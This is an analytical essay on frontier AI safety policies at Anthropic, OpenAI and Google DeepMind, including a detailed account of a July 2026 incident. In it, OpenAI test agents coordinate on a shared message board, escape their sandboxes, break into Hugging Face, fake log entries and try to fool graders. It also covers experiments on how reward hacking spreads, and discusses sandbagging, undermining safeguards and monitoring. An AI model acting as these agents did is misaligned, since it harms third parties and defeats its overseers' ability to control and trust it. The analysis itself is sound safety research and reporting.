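If bad advice was a large part of the problem, better models remove that part, so the 2025 result is weak reassurance about the models of late 2026. Tacit knowledge may also be less of a barrier than people assume. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest route to misuse requires only foundational laboratory skills. The trial gives this claim some support, since more than half of the internet group learned to keep cells alive without a teacher, many more than Hong and colleagues had expected.

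Testing new models on questions from old transcripts is much faster than running another trial and could keep an old result partly up to date, but it can't show whether a novice would recognise good advice and manage to follow it.

These difficulties don't make a model's help with weapons an emergent problem. A given model probably gives a given novice about the same help from one month to the next, and a large enough trial could measure it. But the measurement goes out of date faster than researchers can make it. Until that changes, treating the hazard as expert-analysable is reasonable only if precautions are in place until the experts have an answer.

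### What version 3 changed

Anthropic rewrote the policy in version 3.0, published on February 24, 2026, and had revised it four more times by July. The policy no longer lists the safeguards that future levels of ability will require, because Anthropic found such lists "overly rigid". It now calls for developers to make a strong argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptably low. Anthropic admits that developers may differ greatly on what counts as a good argument, and thinks outside bodies should ideally judge these arguments.

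In a larger change, Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The table shows both for the two weapons thresholds in version 3.4, which now cover only chemical and biological weapons.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for all frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Known weapons: the model significantly helps people with basic technical training obtain and use a weapon that could cause a catastrophe | Keep ASL-3 safeguards or better | Argue convincingly that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
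| Novel weapons: the model replaces the scarce experts needed to develop a new weapon | Extend safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses, and advise governments on the worst threats | Make the same argument for well-resourced teams, probably with much stronger security against theft |

Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation for known weapons. Its plan for novel weapons falls short of the recommendation because it requires nothing stronger than ASL-3, although it covers more uses.

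In May 2026 Anthropic also reworded the threshold for novel weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) had set it at a model that could significantly help threat actors, such as expert-backed teams, cause damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. The new wording widens the threshold by requiring only damage comparable to COVID-19. But it also requires that the model be able to stand in for one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, a more specific condition that may be harder to meet.

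The third addition is a Risk Report every three to six months. It describes the threats Anthropic considered, the evidence about its models, its safeguards and the remaining risk, and explains whether the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic based the format on its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which argued that the safeguards on Opus 4 met the ASL-3 standard. Since July 2026 Anthropic has had to disclose wherever it removes material from the public version, and to show the complete version to at least 200 employees.

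Outside experts must review a Risk Report only if it covers a model past the policy's threshold for automated research and the public version leaves out important information. Since April 2026 Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, has also been able to ask for a review. Evidence that a model could help make a new biological weapon doesn't make a review compulsory.

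By then the doubt had shifted to the higher threshold, the one for novel weapons. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's assessment of its 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview, says the model had probably crossed the threshold for known weapons. Anthropic judged a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, to be below the threshold for novel weapons. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* points out that this judgement rests mostly on exercises with human experts, possibly fewer than ten, only three of whom commented on chemical weapons. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic rated the risks from both known and novel weapons as low, but stressed how uncertain it was about the novel ones.

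Monitoring of actual use has begun to provide a different kind of evidence. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases, published by Anthropic in September, in which scientists had used Claude for worrying biological research. A trial with undergraduates would have revealed nothing about these cases, but they don't prove that there was a weapons programme, and the lower threshold concerns novices, not trained scientists.

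### Whether the new policy is weaker

Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023 and led the work on version 3 of Anthropic's policy. He defends the new version in Karnofsky (2026), *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He believes that Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks without the old version's public goal, because the work needed help from many busy departments. That goal was ambitious but achievable, unlike the goals for the next level. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of crossing CBRN-4 or the equivalent research threshold within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to protect a model from state-backed thieves by then without a pause, or something close to one, possibly lasting years.

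He also says that declaring a model had crossed CBRN-4 would have obliged Anthropic to slow down or stop, which would have been a major sacrifice. He expected little public benefit from this, because the evidence would have been too ambiguous to persuade anyone else. As a result, he felt an "enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities" in the assessments. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

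This is the best argument for the change, and it comes from someone who was close to the decisions. A capability threshold is useful only if the people measuring can accept the consequences of reporting that a model has crossed it. The activation of ASL-3 for Opus 4 is weak evidence that Anthropic can, because the company considered the burden of ASL-3 reasonable. Nobody knows what it would have reported if the consequence had been a pause.

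Williams and Freund largely accept the argument, though they were rather negative about version 3 until they studied it further. They compare three courses for a company that can't meet its own standard. It could pause and fall behind. It could keep the promise and later use an exception, which would tempt it to argue that the added risk was small. Or it could drop the promise and say why, which they prefer. They point out that the old promise always had an exception. In 2023 the exception covered only an extreme emergency, but the second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones.

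Williams and Freund still raise substantial concerns. They think that without the promise to pause, Anthropic is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to leave out of its reports. They also argue that if Anthropic really believes no company can keep the risk low alone, it should be campaigning harder for regulation.

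Other critics see a broken promise. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one wrote that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another wrote that people had made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky replied that anyone should have expected a completely new kind of policy to change dramatically, and that he had seen few specific examples of who promised what. He also conceded that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that the policy was binding. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz asks whether people can trust the new commitments after Anthropic abandoned earlier ones.

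Anthropic's new plan weakens protection more for novel weapons, where the possible harm is greater, than for known ones. Little has been lost for known weapons, because Anthropic has kept the ASL-3 safeguards and promises to maintain them. For novel weapons, the old policy pointed to ASL-4 safeguards or a pause, while the new plan can be satisfied by applying ASL-3 more widely. Anthropic argues that stronger security is out of reach by quoting RAND's view that SL5, the top level on RAND's scale, is "currently not possible", but Anthropic's own recommendation for novel weapons is roughly SL4, one level down.

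Safety arguments are a sensible replacement for lists when nobody knows what the right list would be. They also give the writer more discretion, so they depend on a reader who can reject them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, complains that the August report concedes versions of his objections in several places but leaves its conclusions unchanged. At present, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. The board and the trust must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on what competitors are doing.

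Karnofsky's remedy for the pressure on assessors was to reduce the negative consequences of reporting that a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic could also give the judgement to people who don't face those consequences. The simplest way would be to require an outside review whenever Anthropic can't rule out that a model has crossed the threshold for novel weapons. It applied the same "can't rule out" test to itself in May 2025.

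## OpenAI's tracked risks and its cyber threshold

In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI uses five criteria, based partly on Meta's policy, to decide whether a hazard should have a threshold at all. This step comes before the one Anthropic had trouble with, which was deciding whether its models had crossed a threshold. One of OpenAI's criteria is whether anyone can measure the danger, so the framework comes close to sorting hazards by regime, though OpenAI doesn't describe it that way.

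### The five criteria and what they sort

The second version of the framework, dated April 15, 2025, deals only with severe harm. OpenAI sets the bar at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It "tracks" a hazard that meets all five criteria:

1. Plausible: someone can trace a causal path from a model's abilities to severe harm.
2. Measurable: testers can build or borrow evaluations that closely follow the potential for that harm.
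3. Severe: the harm could reach the scale in OpenAI's definition.
4. Net new: nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools of 2021.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or have no feasible way to put it right.

Each tracked hazard has two thresholds. A model is High if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model is Critical if it opens a new kind of route with no ready precedent, and OpenAI then needs safeguards even while developing it. Hazards that don't meet every criterion for tracking but could still contribute to severe harm go into "research categories", where OpenAI promises to work on tests and on explaining how the harm could happen.

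| Hazard | Category | What OpenAI plans to do |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Apply the High and Critical thresholds |
| Cyberattacks | Tracked | Apply the High and Critical thresholds |
| AI self-improvement | Tracked | Apply the High and Critical thresholds |
| Long-range autonomy: carrying out a long attack without human direction | Research | Report on safeguards against misalignment if the model is High or Critical for a tracked hazard |
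| Sandbagging: deliberately doing worse on tests | Research | Find a way around it, or assume a cautious upper limit on the model's ability |
| Autonomous replication: surviving, spreading and resisting shutdown | Research | Move it to the tracked list |
| Undermining safeguards, for example by deceiving overseers | Research | Make sure the safeguards on a High or Critical model can withstand it |
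| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research | Strengthen safeguards in consultation with the US government |
| Persuasion | Neither | Restrict political uses and investigate misuse |

For the research categories, OpenAI calls these "potential" responses.

### How closely the criteria follow the regimes

A risk that meets the first two criteria is one that experts can analyse. Severity and novelty only determine whether it deserves so much attention. The tracked risks are therefore roughly those that OpenAI thinks specialists can assess before release.

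Nuclear weapons are an exception. Physicists have understood them for decades, but much of the knowledge is secret, and OpenAI says nobody can fully study their development outside a classified setting. A government laboratory could probably measure how much a model helps with building them. OpenAI's criterion therefore doesn't distinguish between hazards that only some institutions can measure and hazards that nobody can. The company still trains its models to refuse help with nuclear weapons, but no test result on nuclear risk obliges it to hold back a release.

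Self-improvement is a mismatch in the other direction. OpenAI can measure this ability by estimating how much a model speeds up its researchers, and it defines the Critical threshold partly as making a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. But it describes the consequences of such a speed-up as hard to predict, so the harm looks emergent.

The fifth criterion excludes most harm that builds up slowly. Emotional dependence on a chatbot, for example, would probably fail it however many users were affected, because it takes months to develop and people can often recover from it. OpenAI published the framework nine days before it released the flattering version of ChatGPT.

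OpenAI tracked persuasion in the first version of its framework, then removed it, arguing that many of the problems need solutions from society as a whole and that persuasion doesn't meet the criteria. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported this as a decision to stop treating mass manipulation as a critical risk. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepts that society has to respond too, but doesn't think that excuses OpenAI. He points to the old Critical threshold, which described content persuasive enough to make almost anyone act on a belief against their own interests. A model that could do this would surely be capable of severe harm. The better argument for removing persuasion is that nobody knows how to test for it, but that supports making it a research category.

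### When nobody can measure a severe hazard

The weak point in OpenAI's rule is that how easily people can measure a hazard has little to do with how bad it is. Sandbagging and undermining safeguards make every other hazard worse, because they defeat the tests and controls that OpenAI relies on. They are also unusually hard to measure, since a model that hides its abilities from testers will probably also hide that it is doing so. Yet neither has a threshold that would by itself stop a release. The rule also discourages OpenAI from developing good tests, because a company that never develops one for a hazard never has to track that hazard. OpenAI set no deadline for developing them.

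The defence is that a threshold doesn't bind a company if nobody can test whether a model has crossed it. Suppose OpenAI had promised, without specifying a test, to stop if a model became able to undermine its safeguards. Managers who wanted to release the model could deny that it had this ability, critics could insist that it did, and neither side could prove its case. Anthropic's trouble with its higher thresholds suggests this worry is realistic. An untestable promise might also make people take the testable ones less seriously.

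This is a good defence of not writing a threshold, but companies can use other kinds of rule. They can require isolation and monitoring for every model above some general level of ability, without first measuring how inclined it is to misbehave. Biosafety staff similarly keep a poorly understood relative of a dangerous virus at the highest biosafety level. OpenAI's proposed response to sandbagging follows the same logic by assuming a cautious upper limit on ability. In August 2026, the company announced a much broader rule of this kind when it could no longer rule out that a new model was Critical for cyberattacks.

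### How OpenAI decided that Astra was Critical

For cyberattacks, a model is High if it removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks. It might automate whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets, for example. It is Critical if it can do either of two things:

- Without human intervention, find previously unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems and develop working attacks on them, at every level of severity.
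- Devise and carry out a new attack strategy against hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

Security staff call a previously unknown flaw a zero-day, because defenders have had no days to fix it.

OpenAI released the first model it treated as High for cyberattacks in February 2026. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, announced that OpenAI had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical for Astra, a model still in development. *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, confirmed that Astra was Critical. The model went on sale later that month as GPT-6 Astra, about seven months after the first High model, and OpenAI calls it the first to reach Critical.

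The framework provides for automated tests with pass marks chosen in advance, followed by slower "deep dives" in which experts check what the results mean. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, an automated test in which a model has to turn known flaws into working attacks. A perfect score shows only that the test has become too easy, and the model might have seen the answers in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra took control of the program much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, and wrote far less text to do it. It also found and used two zero-days.

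The expert assessments are more relevant to the definition of Critical, which depends on finding unknown flaws rather than exploiting known ones. Astra found new flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a web file. It also found several new flaws in a hardened operating system and used them to give an ordinary user account full control.

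These results are impressive, but they don't fully match the threshold's wording. OpenAI described attacks on one browser and one operating system, whereas the definition refers to "many" critical systems and all levels of severity. OpenAI also paraphrased "without human intervention" as without a person guiding each step, a looser condition. It may have had more evidence than it published, and if it was wrong, it probably erred on the side of caution. But it may also have had a commercial motive for a high rating. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI sees selling its models to defenders as a crucial source of revenue, and those customers may well find a Critical rating attractive.

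### A partial stop

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development as a feature these policies share. Under OpenAI's framework, if a model is Critical, the company must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The framework describes the High standard in detail but doesn't define a Critical one.

On August 7, OpenAI paused only the internal work on Astra that fell short of new security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted access to networks and tools. It also began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent and promised to work with government agencies and outside safety groups on testing. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company voluntarily told the White House about the delay.

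A separate pause overlapped with this one. In July, OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra wasn't involved, but OpenAI then stopped some reinforcement learning on its newest models, including Astra, for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28.

The partial stop is consistent with the framework only if "cannot rule out" is different from a finding that a model is Critical. OpenAI has not always made that distinction. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document about its legal duties, says that the company has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. If OpenAI had done the same with Astra on August 7, the instruction to halt would have applied to the whole project. When it did find that Astra was Critical, on September 1, it had also decided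 that the safeguards were sufficient. It announced both conclusions in the same post, so Astra was never officially Critical without sufficient safeguards.

OpenAI had a practical reason to stop only some of the work, because it can't test safeguards on Astra without running the model. A complete halt would also have stopped the research that made Astra safer. But OpenAI worked out what a Critical model needed while it had one waiting for release, and then judged whether it had met its own standard. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes the recommendation, OpenAI's leaders can reject it, and a committee of the board oversees them. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the *Financial Times* reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but the company says the team remains.

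### Why the evidence for release was weaker

OpenAI had to show that outsiders couldn't misuse Astra and that Astra wouldn't launch an attack by itself. In a set of cyberattack jailbreak attempts, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker tried ten different jailbreaks, each with an independent 8.5% chance of working, at least one would succeed 59% of the time (1 − 0.915^10). For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figure would be over 99%. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI also has classifiers that block requests and staff who look for abuse, but the calculation shows why refusals alone would not be enough.

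To test Astra's own behaviour, OpenAI gave it very hard or impossible hacking tasks and left the surrounding security systems exposed as bait. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its normal safeguards off, attacked the bait in 56% of the tests. Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but the strength of the evidence depends on how many tests OpenAI ran. If it ran 100, a model that attacked the bait 3% of the time would have about a 5% chance of passing them all (0.97^100). Over a million such tasks, that model would attack the bait about 30,000 times.

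The larger problem is that good behaviour is weaker evidence than a working attack. A model can't fake a successful break-in to a browser, so the finding that Astra was Critical is fairly secure. But a model could behave well in a test because it recognised the test. The decision to release Astra therefore depended partly on whether it would sandbag or undermine safeguards, two hazards for which OpenAI has no thresholds.

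OpenAI compensated with restrictions on use. At first, only a small group of testers would be able to use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work. Defenders would get wider access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Astra refuses more requests from accounts that OpenAI considers risky. Separate classifiers check the model's reasoning and actions, and can stop a task that looks unauthorised. OpenAI admitted that this would sometimes interrupt harmless work, including long tasks unrelated to security. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that the limits would also stop some agencies and businesses from repairing their own systems. Delaying these repairs makes people less safe if attackers have a similar model, so the restrictions need regular review.

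### What became of the revision

In April 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework again before any model reached Critical, but Astra reached it before the update. On August 18, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed a broader approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", and promised to "evolve" the framework to cover training as well as deployment. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, described this as a rewrite and quoted OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying "For AI, you should expect the unexpected". Pachocki's advice is much closer to the method for an emergent problem than anything in the April 2025 text.

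OpenAI appears not to have published a new version by early December 2026. If so, the 2025 text still stands, and no hazard has formally changed category. What the company has published instead is a series of related documents:

- OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, from September 16, set out how it would track and disclose cases of models behaving in unintended ways.
- OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 28, called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and said that a framework to codify this was in progress.
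- OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 18, described controls for each stage from research to release.

On December 1, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarised a further proposal that developers agree on limits and show that their safeguards work before passing each one. OpenAI suggested partly using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to judge when a model reaches a limit. Perplexity would be another proxy, like training compute. OpenAI did not specify the exact threshold or how a developer would pass the check.

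OpenAI's practice has changed more than its categories have. Since August, it has required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. In the most serious cases, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it monitors. The requirement is binding even if no one has shown that a model would undermine its safeguards, a hazard OpenAI still can't measure well.

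The *Frontier Governance Framework* also covers two hazards that OpenAI had left off its tracked list, harmful manipulation and loss of control, because the European Code requires developers to assess them. It also uses a much lower threshold for severe harm, close to the one in California's law. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. For loss of control, it describes three tiers of ability. In the middle tier, a model can reliably evade many forms of detection. These tiers are also exploratory, except for self-improvement.

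One advantage of the European list is that a company can't drop a listed hazard merely for lack of a good test. OpenAI still calls the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, so the framework's older way of sorting risks still matters for decisions that go beyond what the law requires.

### How Google DeepMind separates misuse from misalignment

Google DeepMind set its thresholds differently in version 3 of its Frontier Safety Framework, published in September 2025. It calls them Critical Capability Levels. Those for misuse describe what a person could do with a model, and cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. DeepMind added manipulation in that version, five months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion. Two well-informed companies reached opposite conclusions about nearly the same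 hazard, so sorting risks depends on judgement as well as on the state of the science.

For misaligned models, DeepMind looks for "instrumental reasoning", meaning the ability to understand their situation well enough, and act stealthily enough, to undermine human control. A model reaches the first level when, without added safeguards, DeepMind can no longer rule out that it could do this. At that level, DeepMind suggests an automated monitor that reads the model's reasoning. A model reaches the second level when DeepMind can't rule this out even with such monitoring. DeepMind has described this approach as exploratory. The company also requires a safety argument before large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research, because a misaligned model could do harm inside the company before any customer had access to it.

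OpenAI also distinguishes malicious users from misaligned models, but only when it chooses safeguards. Its tracked thresholds cover weapons, cyberattacks and self-improvement, and OpenAI normally has to show that it has protections against misalignment only once a model crosses one of them. Under DeepMind's scheme, stealth alone can trigger safeguards. The difference matters for a model that is mediocre at chemistry and hacking but good at concealing what it does.

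DeepMind's levels don't remove the measurement problem, because a sufficiently stealthy model might also hide that ability from tests. But DeepMind sets the threshold at the point where it "cannot rule out" a loss of control, so a failed or ambiguous test is at least a reason for caution. For the second level, DeepMind offers only further research. If a model reached that level, DeepMind would have to invent the safeguards while the model was on hold, as OpenAI did last August.

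## The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's test agents

Companies usually measure a model's abilities by running many copies of it, each on its own task, and counting how many succeed. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI was testing this way found a way to contact one another, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. On August 26, OpenAI published a long technical report on the incident, and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a long account of what the agents did and wrote. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

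### How the agents reached Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. Each agent receives a program with a known flaw and must use the flaw to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such work, to measure the most its models could do. The agents ran in sandboxes, which are closed computing environments. They had no direct access to the internet, but they could install software from a store that OpenAI ran inside its research network.

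The trouble began in May, during training. Some agents had tasks that depended on files they couldn't reach, and they left notes in the store asking other agents for help. By May 26 agents had used a flaw in the store to get onto the internet, and an internal team had noticed one of them doing so. OpenAI gives this sequence for what followed:

- **June 26–27:** Agents working on ExploitGym took administrator control of the store. A monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to agents using the store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop the test.
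- **July 4–7:** The agents' heavy traffic crashed the store. Staff found signs of the takeover, rebuilt the store, removed the credentials that all the agents shared and blocked the flaw. OpenAI then resumed testing.
- **July 8:** Agents got onto the internet through a different flaw and started a new message board.
- **July 10–11:** An agent found working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed online. The next morning an agent uploaded a booby-trapped dataset that made a Hugging Face server reveal private data, and by the afternoon agents were running commands on the company's servers.
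- **July 12–13:** A large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, and Wijk and colleagues don't know why. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.
- **July 19:** Agents running on a different unreleased model found material that earlier agents had left in the store. They used it to regain administrator control, then took over a group of OpenAI's own computers. An alert finally led staff to stop the test.

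Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI discovered its role on July 20, when stolen credentials in its files matched ones that Hugging Face had already replaced. By then its agents had copied four of Hugging Face's private code repositories. About 95% of the attacking agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

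### The assumptions behind the test

OpenAI treated containment as a well-understood problem. Sandboxes, blocked connections and an approved software store are standard measures that would normally contain an ordinary program. The design depended on the store being safe from the agents that used it. But every agent had the same credentials for the store, and its makers hadn't built it to hide one user's activity from another.

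OpenAI also measured each agent separately. A score on ExploitGym reflects one model's skill only if each copy works alone, and nobody seems to have tested what the copies would do if they interacted.

Many of the tasks were also impossible, because the flaw an agent had to use couldn't produce the flag. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to join. OpenAI had trained this model not to give up, and an agent that gave up easily would have done much less damage.

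### What one agent would not have revealed

Suppose one agent in 200 can find a way out of its sandbox. Testers who examine 20 agents separately have only about a 10% chance of seeing one escape (1 − 0.995^20). Among 1,200 isolated agents, about six would get out, but all 1,200 can get out if those six can post instructions where the others will read them.

The real agents shared discoveries in a similar way. After an agent posted the method for extracting data from Hugging Face, hundreds left other projects to join the attack. Wijk and colleagues counted over 70,000 messages and files. One agent with a large budget sent hundreds of assignments. The agents also developed conventions for reserving a job, vetoing a plan and signing messages to prevent impersonation.

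Some of the agents' experiments made sense only for a group. An agent stops running once it submits its answer, so it can't see how the grading works. Several agents therefore left scripts that would report to the message board when the grading program started. Others risked crashing their own runs to learn something useful to the rest, sometimes under pressure from another agent. An agent tested alone has no other agents to take such risks for.

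The agents also treated one another's behaviour as a reason to continue. One noted that attacking outside systems was beyond the task's scope, then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined. The agents occasionally restrained one another. When one asked whether to email a dataset's owner for access, another vetoed this as social engineering. But a search of the transcripts found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that alerted one.

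Some of this behavior needed only one agent. In May, before the message board existed, a single agent with an impossible spreadsheet task tried to break through the store to the internet, so a test of one agent could have revealed that tendency. OpenAI also attributes the main chain of the Hugging Face break-in to a single instance of its research model, so one agent might have got quite far alone. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even over a long run, but they say judging how hard some of them were would take further experiments.

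### What the agents were looking for

Within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task. Submitting those flags would have earned them perfect scores. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected a grading program to check whether they had used the intended flaw, so they spent days trying to fool that check, which OpenAI hadn't included.

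The agents attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how the grading worked. Wijk and colleagues had AI models analyse the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 wanted information about the grader or access to it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts. About 60% were mainly trying to understand the grader, and about 30% were mainly looking for solutions or earlier attempts. Only 21 mentioned helping other agents or the group.

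OpenAI puts more weight on theft of the answers, saying the agents tried to cheat "by finding the solutions online". The motive affects the remedy, because keeping answers off the internet would do little to stop an agent that is trying to study the grader. Wijk and colleagues have the better case, since many agents were already sure that their task had no legitimate solution. But the motives overlap, because a record of an earlier attempt might show both an answer and how the grader treated it.

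The evidence has serious limits, most of which Wijk and colleagues point out. They had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read the transcripts. It made errors that they didn't catch for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. They didn't check the classification of motives in detail. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries, because agents had learned to make the log show a different command from the one they ran. All the fakes the investigators found were small tests, but more convincing ones would have been harder to find.

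OpenAI also set the investigation's scope, excluding the events of July 19, the effectiveness of its safeguards and how the behaviour arose in training. It could remove non-public information from the report, though Wijk and colleagues say they disclosed any removal that was important to their conclusions. Readers who commented on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* objected that such an inquiry should not be called independent, and that using a participant to analyse the evidence would fail completely if the models were colluding. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice and gave them more data each time. But it had closed off access to the research model, so they couldn't rerun the test with one condition changed, such as removing the message board or the impossible tasks.

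### Vaid's experiments on how cheating spreads

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) supplies some of those missing comparisons, though for reward hacking, a much milder offence. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a fault in the grading. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents from six frontier models.

The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was faulty and correct code failed it. An agent could honestly submit correct code anyway or report the fault, or it could cheat by writing code to pass the faulty test, which the instructions forbade. In most experiments, agents could see a record of their teammates' earlier work, and Vaid varied the record's contents.

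| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |
| In a network of 256 agents, at least one cheating neighbour | 44% |
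| In a network of 256 agents, no cheating neighbour | 2% |

The rows come from different experiments, so small differences between them mean little. The large differences are convincing, because in most cases Vaid controlled what the agents saw. The reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but a rejected cheat still shows other agents how to do it, and a third of the agents that saw a cheat in the record cheated.

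Some agents also cheated without an example to copy. In new teams with an empty record, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. With that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, and without it only 4 of 68 agents in teams did. The first cheating therefore came from the wording of the task, and it then spread as agents interacted.

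Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the latest code from six neighbours, with nothing marked as accepted or rejected. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were honest. On the first problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. When the honest agents posted warnings, it reached only 12%. In smaller teams, warnings worked much less well if agents had seen the cheat accepted, with 82% cheating after a warning, compared with 20% if the cheat had no label.

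The habit only sometimes carried over to new problems. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the gap shrank, with rates of 39% and 32%. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

Models don't always copy the cheats they see. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid tested only one Anthropic model, and notes that another team found an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

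In both the experiments and the break-in, agents faced a task with no legitimate solution, knew that the shortcut was against the rules, and used it more readily after seeing others do so. But writing code to satisfy one faulty test is very different from attacking another company. Also, most of the agents on OpenAI's message board found the board while already looking for a way to cheat, whereas Vaid's agents rarely cheated alone. The experiments are good evidence that testing agents one at a time can badly underestimate how often they will break a rule alongside other agents. They don't show how serious those violations could become, or that ordinary models would have attacked Hugging Face.

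### A new kind of problem or a familiar security failure

On November 16, California sued OpenAI over the attack. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of the company's poor security practices (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The state also accuses OpenAI of deceiving the public and obstructing the inquiry (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The complaint alleges that OpenAI officials admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The state wants a court to order changes at the company (Associated Press, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

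OpenAI's own report supports much of the argument that the break-in was a familiar kind of failure. Giving every agent the same credentials and letting untrusted code reach a shared service are old mistakes with known remedies. OpenAI writes that basic measures such as limiting privileges and separating systems "remain as vital as ever". Staff also had warnings in May, June and early July, and the company concedes that some of those warnings could have led to an earlier response.

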